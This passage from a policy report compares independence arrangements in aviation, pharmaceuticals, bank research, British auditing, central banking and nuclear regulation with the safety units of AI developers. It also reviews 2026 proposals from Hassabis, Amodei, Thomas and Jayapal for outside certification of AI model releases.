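Less biased ratings were not always more useful to investors. Kadan and colleagues found that buy recommendations became more informative because they were rarer, but recommendations as a whole became less informative. Many banks had switched from five rating levels to three, and analysts issued more neutral ratings that gave investors little information.

Separation may also have reduced the amount of stock research. Before 2003, banks could fund research partly from the deals that analysts helped to win. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, argues that it is "not a coincidence" that Wall Street has produced much less research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies (freewritings.law, *SEC Consents to Modifications to Global Research Settlement*, 2025). The timing alone does not prove his point, since banks have had other reasons to cut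 research. But it is a reasonable warning that if a safety unit's work used to pay for itself by helping the business, someone has to replace that money when the two separate.

### The end of the settlement's terms

The settlement's special restrictions no longer apply. In December 2025 the SEC consented to ending the remaining ones, saying this was in the public interest (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The federal court in New York has since approved the change.

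Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. FINRA's Rule 2241 has governed conflicts of interest in research since 2015 and covers more than 250 firms that were never part of the settlement. It requires barriers between analysts and bankers, and it bars bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay, but it does not require a chaperone for every conversation. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, had criticised the loss of the chaperone requirement in *The Wall Street Journal*. Cook replies that the settlement did not stop analysts at several of the sanctioned banks from improperly soliciting business in connection with a 2014 share offering, and that regulators have brought all their later cases under the general rules.

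He is right that a rule for everyone is fairer than special rules for 12 banks, several of which no longer exist. But the earlier general rules, which Rule 2241 replaced, seem to have had little effect at banks outside the settlement, at least up to 2009. Rule 2241 is stricter, but none of the studies above covers the years since it took effect. It may also change, because in October 2026 FINRA listed the research rules among those it wants to "streamline", as far as the law allows.

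The sanctioned banks had the right to ask for changes to the restrictions after five years, and they did so in 2009 and again in 2025. For AI developers, this shows that even a court-ordered separation can be temporary. The next few years could show whether the improvement at the banks depended on the restrictions or had become a habit.

### Separating audit from consulting in Britain

British regulators tried separating auditing from accounting firms' other work without waiting for a law. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders, but the company's managers may also buy tax advice or consulting from the same firm. After several large companies collapsed, including the construction group Carillion in 2018, critics argued that the four biggest audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had become too reluctant to challenge managers.

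In 2020 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, asked the Big Four audit firms to separate their British audit practices from the rest of their business while keeping both under one owner. All four agreed and met the 2024 deadline, according to the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024). Each firm now has an audit board with an independent chair and discloses more about money passing between audit and other work. Each audit practice also has its own leaders and financial statements, according to CPIA, a think tank on auditing.

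The separate accounts matter because the regulator's principles aim to stop audit partners from persistently taking out more profit than the audit practice earns. A partner then gains less from keeping a consulting client happy. Under the FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), each practice also regularly sends the regulator its financial statements and indicators of audit quality. No AI developer publishes anything similar for its safety unit, although a simple account of the unit's staff, spending and computing power would make cuts much easier to notice.

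The firms still control appointments, subject to oversight by the audit board. Enforcement is the weak point because a firm that broke the principles would face a critical report and perhaps pressure from the regulator, but no specific penalty. In 2022 the government promised a new regulator with the power to impose operational separation, and a reserve power to separate the firms' audit business from their other businesses completely. It has since dropped both plans, according to CPIA (2026), which thinks the voluntary arrangement has worked without them.

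Tax Research UK's *The Financial Reporting Council refuses to bite the bullet* (2020) argued that separating audit without splitting the firms "makes no sense at all". The two businesses still share a brand and an owner, so a consulting scandal hurts the auditors and a lost audit client may hurt the consultants. A full split has drawbacks too. EY abandoned a planned worldwide split in 2023, partly because its leaders could not agree on how to divide the tax specialists whom auditors also need. An AI developer would have the same difficulty dividing engineers who both build models and know how to test them.

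Sarah Rapson, executive director of supervision at the regulator, the FRC, pointed to "notable improvements in audit quality at the Big Four" since 2020, in a statement quoted in *Big Four firms conclude operational separation transition* by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. The FRC's inspectors rated 67% of the audits they examined at the largest firms as good or needing only limited improvement in 2020, and 77% in 2023.

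This improvement is hard to attribute to separation. Most of it came before the transition had finished, and those figures include some firms outside the big four. Firms were also responding to closer inspections and large fines. In 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its Carillion audits, fined the partner in charge £350,000, and excluded him from the profession for ten years.

Comparing these firms with firms that did not separate is not very informative. The FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025) reports that the largest firms still do better audits than others in the market for listed companies, banks and insurers. But the largest firms also have more money and staff, which alone could explain the difference. ICAEW's *FRC publishes annual audit firm inspection results* reports that ICAEW's reviewers found 90% of big-four audits good or generally acceptable, and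 also saw good work across a wide range of other firms.

### Which features go with success

Four industries are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, especially since regulators tend to introduce several at once after a scandal. The table compares the industries on five features that seem likely to matter.

| Feature | Boeing | Medicines | Bank analysts | British auditors | AI developers |
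|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval of the people who judge | FAA approves each member | EU law sets qualifications | Registration and exams | Professional licence | None |
| Personal liability | Penalties for supervisors who interfere | Qualified Persons in the EU, executives in the US | Analysts certify that ratings are their own views | Fines and bans for audit partners | No specific duty on safety officers |
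| Pay protected from the business | No | No | Yes, from bankers | Partly | Rarely, and many hold shares |
| Inspection by a regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No routine inspections |
| Settled standards | Detailed, but weaker for new designs | Detailed | Few, but share prices provide a later check | Detailed | None for dangerous capabilities |

The best numbers come from the sanctioned banks, which combined protected pay and restricted contact with heavy penalties and close scrutiny. Banks with a milder version of the same separation, and no comparable punishment, changed much less. At Boeing, the unit had legal independence and a regulator to turn to, but its members depended on the company for their pay and careers. These cases suggest that a separate reporting line does little unless someone outside the firm can find out about pressure on the unit and punish it. This fits the argument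 that separation constrains a firm only when overriding the unit would hurt the firm more than it would help.

Protected pay seems to help, though the evidence is indirect. The panel on Boeing named salary as one of the remaining routes for retaliation, and three of the five enforcement actions against banks outside the settlement concerned pay. Pay protection would be one of the easier features for an AI developer to copy, since it needs no new law. The banks' rule that pay should depend on accuracy would be harder to adapt. An analyst who wrongly recommends a stock will see its price fall, but if a safety unit blocks a model, nobody learns what the model would have done. A developer could instead reward the unit for predictions that can be checked, such as how quickly outsiders will get around a safeguard.

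Personal liability makes certifiers more careful, and it lets a Qualified Person tell an impatient manager that signing would risk suspension. But someone who faces punishment for approving a bad product and none for rejecting a good one will tend to reject too much. Even experts disagree about how dangerous AI models are, so few good candidates might accept personal liability for certifying them. A milder version would copy the statement that American stock analysts have to sign. A safety officer could certify that a finding reflects their own view and disclose whether any of their pay depended on it. The officer could then be punished for signing dishonestly, but not for making a reasonable mistake.

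An outside licence protects a unit by limiting whom the firm can appoint and by giving members a professional standing that they keep if they lose their jobs. An auditor who loses a licence cannot simply move to another firm, so keeping the licence can matter more to the auditor than pleasing any one employer. AI safety has no licensing body, no agreed qualification and only a small pool of experts. Two or three developers employ many of these experts, so the threat of dismissal is more serious for them than for an accountant.

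AI developers lag behind these industries most on standards. A quality unit can compare a tablet with a specification, and an auditor can compare accounts with published rules, though the valsartan case shows that a standard can miss a hazard nobody thought to test for. AI developers write their own thresholds and choose most of their own tests, and no outside body has settled how much help with a biological weapon is too much. A safety unit that refuses a launch must therefore defend its judgement to colleagues who may know the model better. Similarly, delegation at Boeing failed worst on a new kind of software that relied on assumptions about pilots. Those assumptions required judgement, and nobody outside the company had properly checked them.

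Standards for aircraft and medicines grew out of decades of accidents and very large numbers of similar products. AI models change too quickly for that, and society cannot wait for a series of catastrophes to learn from. But standards bodies already know a good deal about protecting valuable files, keeping logs and reporting incidents, so a safety unit could certify those practices first against an outside standard. How dangerous a model is remains a matter of judgement, which the company would have to explain in public.

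## How public institutions differ from arrangements inside a firm

Boeing's engineers, drug makers' quality staff, bank analysts and British auditors all work under a public regulator. A regulator also has superiors, such as a president before an election, who would sometimes prefer a different decision. But a government can protect a regulator in ways a company cannot easily copy, partly because it cannot pass a law that binds its own board.

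### The Federal Reserve and a safety unit compared

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was one of the models for Caputo's proposal to protect safety staff.

| | Federal Reserve Board | Typical safety unit in an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | An act of Congress | A company policy |
| Who can change it | Congress and the president | The chief executive or a majority of the board |
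| Appointment | The president nominates and the Senate confirms | The chief executive chooses |
| Removal | Only for cause, after notice and a hearing | Usually at any time |
| Money | Interest on its own securities | The company's budget |
| Duty to publish | Minutes, accounts and testimony to Congress | Little beyond what disclosure laws require |
| Who can go to court | Governors who lose their jobs, and companies that its rules affect | Hardly anyone, until a model causes harm |
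| Answerable to | Congress and, through elections, the public | Managers, directors and shareholders |

Congress wrote the Fed's main goals, stable prices and high employment, into law. To change them, Congress has to pass another bill, and either the president signs it or two thirds of each house vote to override a veto. This usually takes months and happens in public, while most company boards can rewrite a safety framework at one meeting.

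The Federal Reserve Board has seven members with staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). One term ends every two years, so a president can count on filling only two seats in a four-year term, although presidents usually fill more because many governors leave early. OpenAI's chief executive could replace the whole Safety Advisory Group within a year without dismissing anyone, because its members serve one-year terms.

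The president can remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". In August 2025, President Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook over allegations, which she disputes, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Board. She sued, and the courts have kept her in office. The Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts by 5 votes to 4 in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond before removing them, and that courts can review the reasons.

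The government had argued that any remedy, probably back pay, should wait until the end of the case. The Court disagreed because waiting would interfere with the Fed's independence. A safety officer who sued over a broken employment contract would probably get only money, and by then the company would have launched the model.

The Fed also doesn't have to ask anyone for its budget. Caputo points out that it is funded by interest on government securities it owns. Rising interest rates in 2022 led it to run losses for about three years, but it didn't need money from Congress. Few other public bodies have this protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, charges reactor owners fees, but Congress still decides each year how much the agency may spend.

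The Fed publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting on interest rates and full transcripts about five years later. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally delayed two models, but the public learned of this only because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit. Outsiders can also challenge many agency decisions in court. Judges rarely review interest rates, but banks do sue over the Fed's rules for banks. If a developer's safety unit ignored an alarming test result, customers and neighbours would normally have no legal claim until the model harmed them. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general and California's SB 53 narrow this gap a little, but only public officials can enforce them.

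Independence makes the Fed less answerable to voters, who cannot dismiss a governor they dislike. The usual defence is that elected politicians chose its goals and can change them. A safety unit's decisions also affect the public, but it has no such public mandate, even if it is completely independent of the chief executive.

A company could copy several of these features fairly easily, including long staggered terms, hearings before dismissal and published minutes. Copying a mandate that its own directors cannot change would be much harder.

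### What central bank independence has achieved

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries over the decades after 1955. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Average inflation was about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and over 7% in Italy and New Zealand. Independence seemed to lower inflation with little effect on growth or unemployment.

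Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that politicians gave central banks independence, and left them alone when their policies hurt, in countries where the financial industry was strong. Banks and other financial firms dislike inflation and are well placed to lobby against it. Posen attributed independence to this industry's support rather than the general public's, and pointed out that independence would be unnecessary if everybody wanted stable prices.

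To test this, Posen built an index of how effectively each country's financial firms could oppose inflation. It gave higher scores to countries where single firms combined several kinds of banking, where the central bank did not also supervise banks, where government was federal, and where the legislature had few parties. He applied it to 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989 and to a larger group that included 15 developing ones. Both independence and inflation varied with the strength of financial opposition. This weakens the simple comparison between independence and inflation, but it does not prove that lobbying was the cause, because the features in the index could affect inflation in other ways.

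He also disputed that independence had no drawbacks. Several studies had found that reducing inflation led to at least as many job losses in countries with independent central banks as elsewhere, and possibly more. In developing countries, laws that made the central bank independent did not predict lower inflation, because some governments ignored them.

Later research has used more countries and tracked changes in the law over time. *Beyond the Central Bank Independence Veil* (Masciandaro and Romelli, 2018) examined 65 countries from 1972 to 2014 and again found that independence helped reduce inflation. But countries often reform their central banks after a period of high inflation, which might have fallen anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* adds that some studies mixed years of fixed and floating exchange rates, under which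 central banks behave differently.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) argue in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* that reform works best where politicians face moderate constraints, which could reconcile these findings. In their account, reform achieves little where constraints are already strong, because policy is not very distorted to begin with, or where they are very weak, because politicians get around the new rules. They also describe a "seesaw effect", in which a government that can no longer print money to please its supporters spends more on them instead. A developer whose safety unit blocks a release might similarly use the model more heavily inside the company, where the unit has less say.

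Independence probably does lower inflation, though by less than the early comparisons suggested. Posen's point may matter more for AI. Central banks had a rich and well-organised industry on their side when they made unpopular decisions. A safety unit might hope for support from insurers, large customers or its own colleagues, but at OpenAI in November 2023 the best-organised groups were the employees and investors who wanted Altman back.

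### Why a measurable target matters

Governments publish inflation figures every month, so anyone can see whether a central bank is failing. In June 2022, US inflation reached 9.1% against the Fed's target of 2%, and the Fed had to explain itself to Congress and the press. New Zealand went further in 1990. Its government and central bank agreed on a target of 0% to 2%, and the law let the government dismiss the governor for missing it. Because the public could check whether the bank met the target, the bank could choose how to pursue it.

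A safety unit has no comparable number. Suppose it carelessly approves ten models, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. So the careless unit will most likely have the same clean record as a careful one, and its managers can cite that record when they propose cutting its budget. An overcautious unit is just as hard to identify, since nobody sees what a blocked model would have done.

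Outsiders can check whether a safety unit followed its procedure and whether its smaller predictions, such as how long a safeguard would hold, came true. Counts of serious incidents also help if staff report them honestly. These checks don't measure what people care about most, so a safety unit needs to publish more of its reasoning than a central bank does to earn the same trust.

### Separating promotion from regulation

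Governments have sometimes asked one agency to both promote an industry and keep it safe, and have usually regretted it after an accident or scandal.

In 1954, Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and licensing reactors, so staff who doubted that a reactor was safe worked for commissioners who wanted more reactors. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the agency's own experts had doubts about the emergency cooling systems it was approving. In 1974, Congress abolished the agency and moved licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

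A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. A presidential commission investigated and found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was too preoccupied with licensing to give overall safety enough attention. It also found that some of the old philosophy of promoting nuclear power survived at the NRC, where many staff had come from the agency it replaced. The presidential commission recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, because it thought the NRC suffered more from unclear responsibility than from political interference.

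The Minerals Management Service had a financial conflict of interest because it leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and enforced the safety rules they had to follow. In 2008, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that some staff who handled the revenue had accepted gifts from oil companies. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The Interior Secretary ordered the agency split within weeks, and by October 2011 three separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue. The split did not go through Congress, so a later secretary could reverse it with another order.

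Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by parliament called the accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. In 2012, Japan set up a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five members need parliament's approval. It also restricted transfers of the authority's staff back to the ministries that promote nuclear power, so that staff would not worry about offending a future employer.

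In November 2024, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let the second reactor at the Tsuruga plant restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first outright refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. The refusal is good evidence that the new regulator can make a costly decision in a doubtful case, as an AI safety unit would have to. The regulator's reviews were also expensive, since they kept most of Japan's reactors shut for years while the country paid for imported fuel.

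All three agencies changed after a disaster or a public dispute had made delay embarrassing. Three Mile Island also suggests that reorganising is not enough if the same people keep their old habits. Larocque found much the same among the bank analysts who stayed on after the 2003 settlement.

### NASA as a public operator

NASA builds and flies its own spacecraft, so its managers have deadlines and budgets much as a company's do. On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

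Public ownership did not protect NASA's safety staff from the pressures that a firm's staff face. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam that hit the shuttle. Managers were trying to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. Engineers had to prove that the damage was dangerous, whereas normally managers would have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

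The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards and approve every exception to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. This is very close to structural separation inside one organisation.

In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching because foam might again come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, though that doesn't show the risk was small. The public knew who had objected, why, and who had taken responsibility. An AI developer that published its overrides in this way would at least let outsiders judge whether they were reasonable.

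### How a government can take independence back

For most of the past century, Congress could protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court narrowed that ruling in *Seila Law* (2020), when it struck down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor* to new situations.

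President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with him and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected president, who can answer to the public for officials only if he can remove them.

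The decision directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of commissions at will. The Fed is the one clear exception so far, because the Court regards it as the successor to two national banks that the country's founders kept away from politics.

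A federal agency that could block an AI release would be applying the law to private companies, which the Supreme Court counts as executive power. Unlike the Fed, it would also have no eighteenth-century predecessor. Congress therefore probably cannot give its leaders the job security that makes the Fed an attractive model. OpenAI, however, could sign contracts that let it dismiss members of its Safety Advisory Group only for cause. While those contracts lasted, the members would have better legal protection against dismissal than the commissioners of a new AI agency.

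Congress still has weaker tools. It could set a quorum for a commission, which would let the Senate stop the commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members. It could also require a supermajority for important decisions, which would give members from the minority party some influence. These rules can stop an agency from, for example, repealing a safety standard, but they would be less helpful if the agency had to act quickly to stop a dangerous model.

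Even the Fed's protection depends on how a president uses the removal procedure. In October 2026, Trump formed a three-person panel, including his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, to consider whether there is cause to remove Cook. The panel is due to hold a closed hearing on 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). *Fed's Cook Calls Trump Panel A 'Façade' To Justify Ouster* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Cook has indicated she will not take part. If the panel recommends removal, she will have to rely on the courts again. A hearing inside a company would have the same weakness if the chief executive chose who conducted it.

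A government can also weaken a regulator without removing its leaders. In May 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing. He also dismissed one of its commissioners a month later. Goldberg (2026), in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, writes that the order directed the agency to refocus on encouraging nuclear power, which seems close to the job Congress took away from nuclear regulators in 1974. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that applicants can now rely on data from projects run by the Department of Energy, which inherited the job of promoting nuclear power. The NRC says it will still review every application independently.

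The agency may find that harder with fewer people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that it had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs. The NRC is also reducing the role of its outside experts. Under a rule due to take effect in February 2027, its advisory committee on reactor safety will lose the authority to recommend new rules and receive an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

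There are respectable arguments for some of these changes. Slow licensing makes nuclear power more expensive, and the advisory committee's chairman supports the new rule. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told an energy conference that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). But a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put the number of regulations under revision at 47 and questioned whether the agency had assessed their combined effect on safety. A safety unit could lose its influence in the same gradual way, through several reasonable-sounding changes to its staff, its methods and its right to an answer.

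Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture should be expected, because a few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. Even without bribery or threats, regulators who spend their days with industry experts may start to see problems as those experts do, especially if they hope to work in the industry later. AI regulators are unusually easy to capture, because a handful of developers employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models and pay them far more than a government can. Japan's restriction on moving back would help, but it could also discourage good candidates from joining.

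### Proposals to move certification out of the firm

Several proposals would give an outside body a say over AI releases. The most popular model is FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how FINRA works. Brokers must join by law, and their fees fund its budget of about $1.3 billion. Most of its directors must be independent of the industry. It writes rules and can fine or ban members, but the SEC supervises it, and members can appeal to the SEC and then to the federal courts.

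Thomas proposes that Congress create a new federal agency and require every large AI developer to join an industry body under it. Each company would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The body could suspend a model or fine its developer. Small changes, such as a new version of a test, would take effect at once, but the agency could reverse them later. Compulsory membership would also ease the pressure from rivals who are free to launch, because a company that held back a model would know that its competitors faced the same rule.

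Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar idea in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He calls for a standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Industry would probably provide most of the funding. At first, developers would voluntarily share their most capable models with the body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

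That second stage would be full certification, since an outsider could stop the release. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If developers had a say, they could prolong the first stage indefinitely. The proposal also focuses on releases, so it could miss dangers that arise during testing, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have done before the attack on Hugging Face that same month.

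Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer a federal agency that could block releases from the start, like the FAA, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The FAA requires an aircraft maker to show that a new design is safe before airlines can fly it. But the draft bill that Anthropic has since shared with Congress would give the government less power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. It could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.

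In a doubtful case, the model would therefore go ahead. The bill would require outside evaluators to review developers regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours, which would help the government build its case. Going through a judge also protects developers from a president who wants to punish a company for political reasons, which matters more after *Slaughter*.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the strictest version. Under her framework, companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's permission to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that each company would also need an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Outside approval would strengthen the officer's position, because a company that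 ignored them might later fail the government's tests. Jayapal has not yet turned the framework into a bill.

| Body | Who pays | Who governs | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (for brokers) | Members, through fees | Mostly independent directors, under the SEC | None over AI, but it can fine and ban brokers |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | A board that includes independent experts, under federal oversight | None at first, then a compulsory test |
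| Thomas's industry body | Members, through fees | Company representatives and independent directors, under a new agency | Can suspend a model |
| Jayapal's charter authority | Companies, through charter fees | The federal government, with advice from state attorneys general | Must approve high-risk systems |

Companies would pay most of the cost under all the AI proposals, but where the fees are compulsory, a company that disliked a finding could not take its money elsewhere. Having few members could still be a problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can anger any one of them without much risk. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with considerable political influence. If all twelve had a seat on the board, independent directors would need at least 13 seats to outvote them.

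A private body of this kind would also inherit the weaknesses of the agency above it. Thomas notes that the agency would need the final say, because the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give private organisations. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the head of that agency for upholding a refusal. The private body's directors would be harder to replace, and they could at least make their objections public.

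Hassabis wanted the new body running before the end of 2026, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that it had stalled. An order could have set up a body but probably could not have forced developers to join, because FINRA's compulsory membership comes from an act of Congress.

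The Trump administration settled for a voluntary accord with several large technology companies on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to ensure that managers fix any problems. These promises describe separation inside a firm fairly well. But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

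Compulsory certification would need a law. Members of both parties support bills that would impose safety rules on the most advanced models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills.
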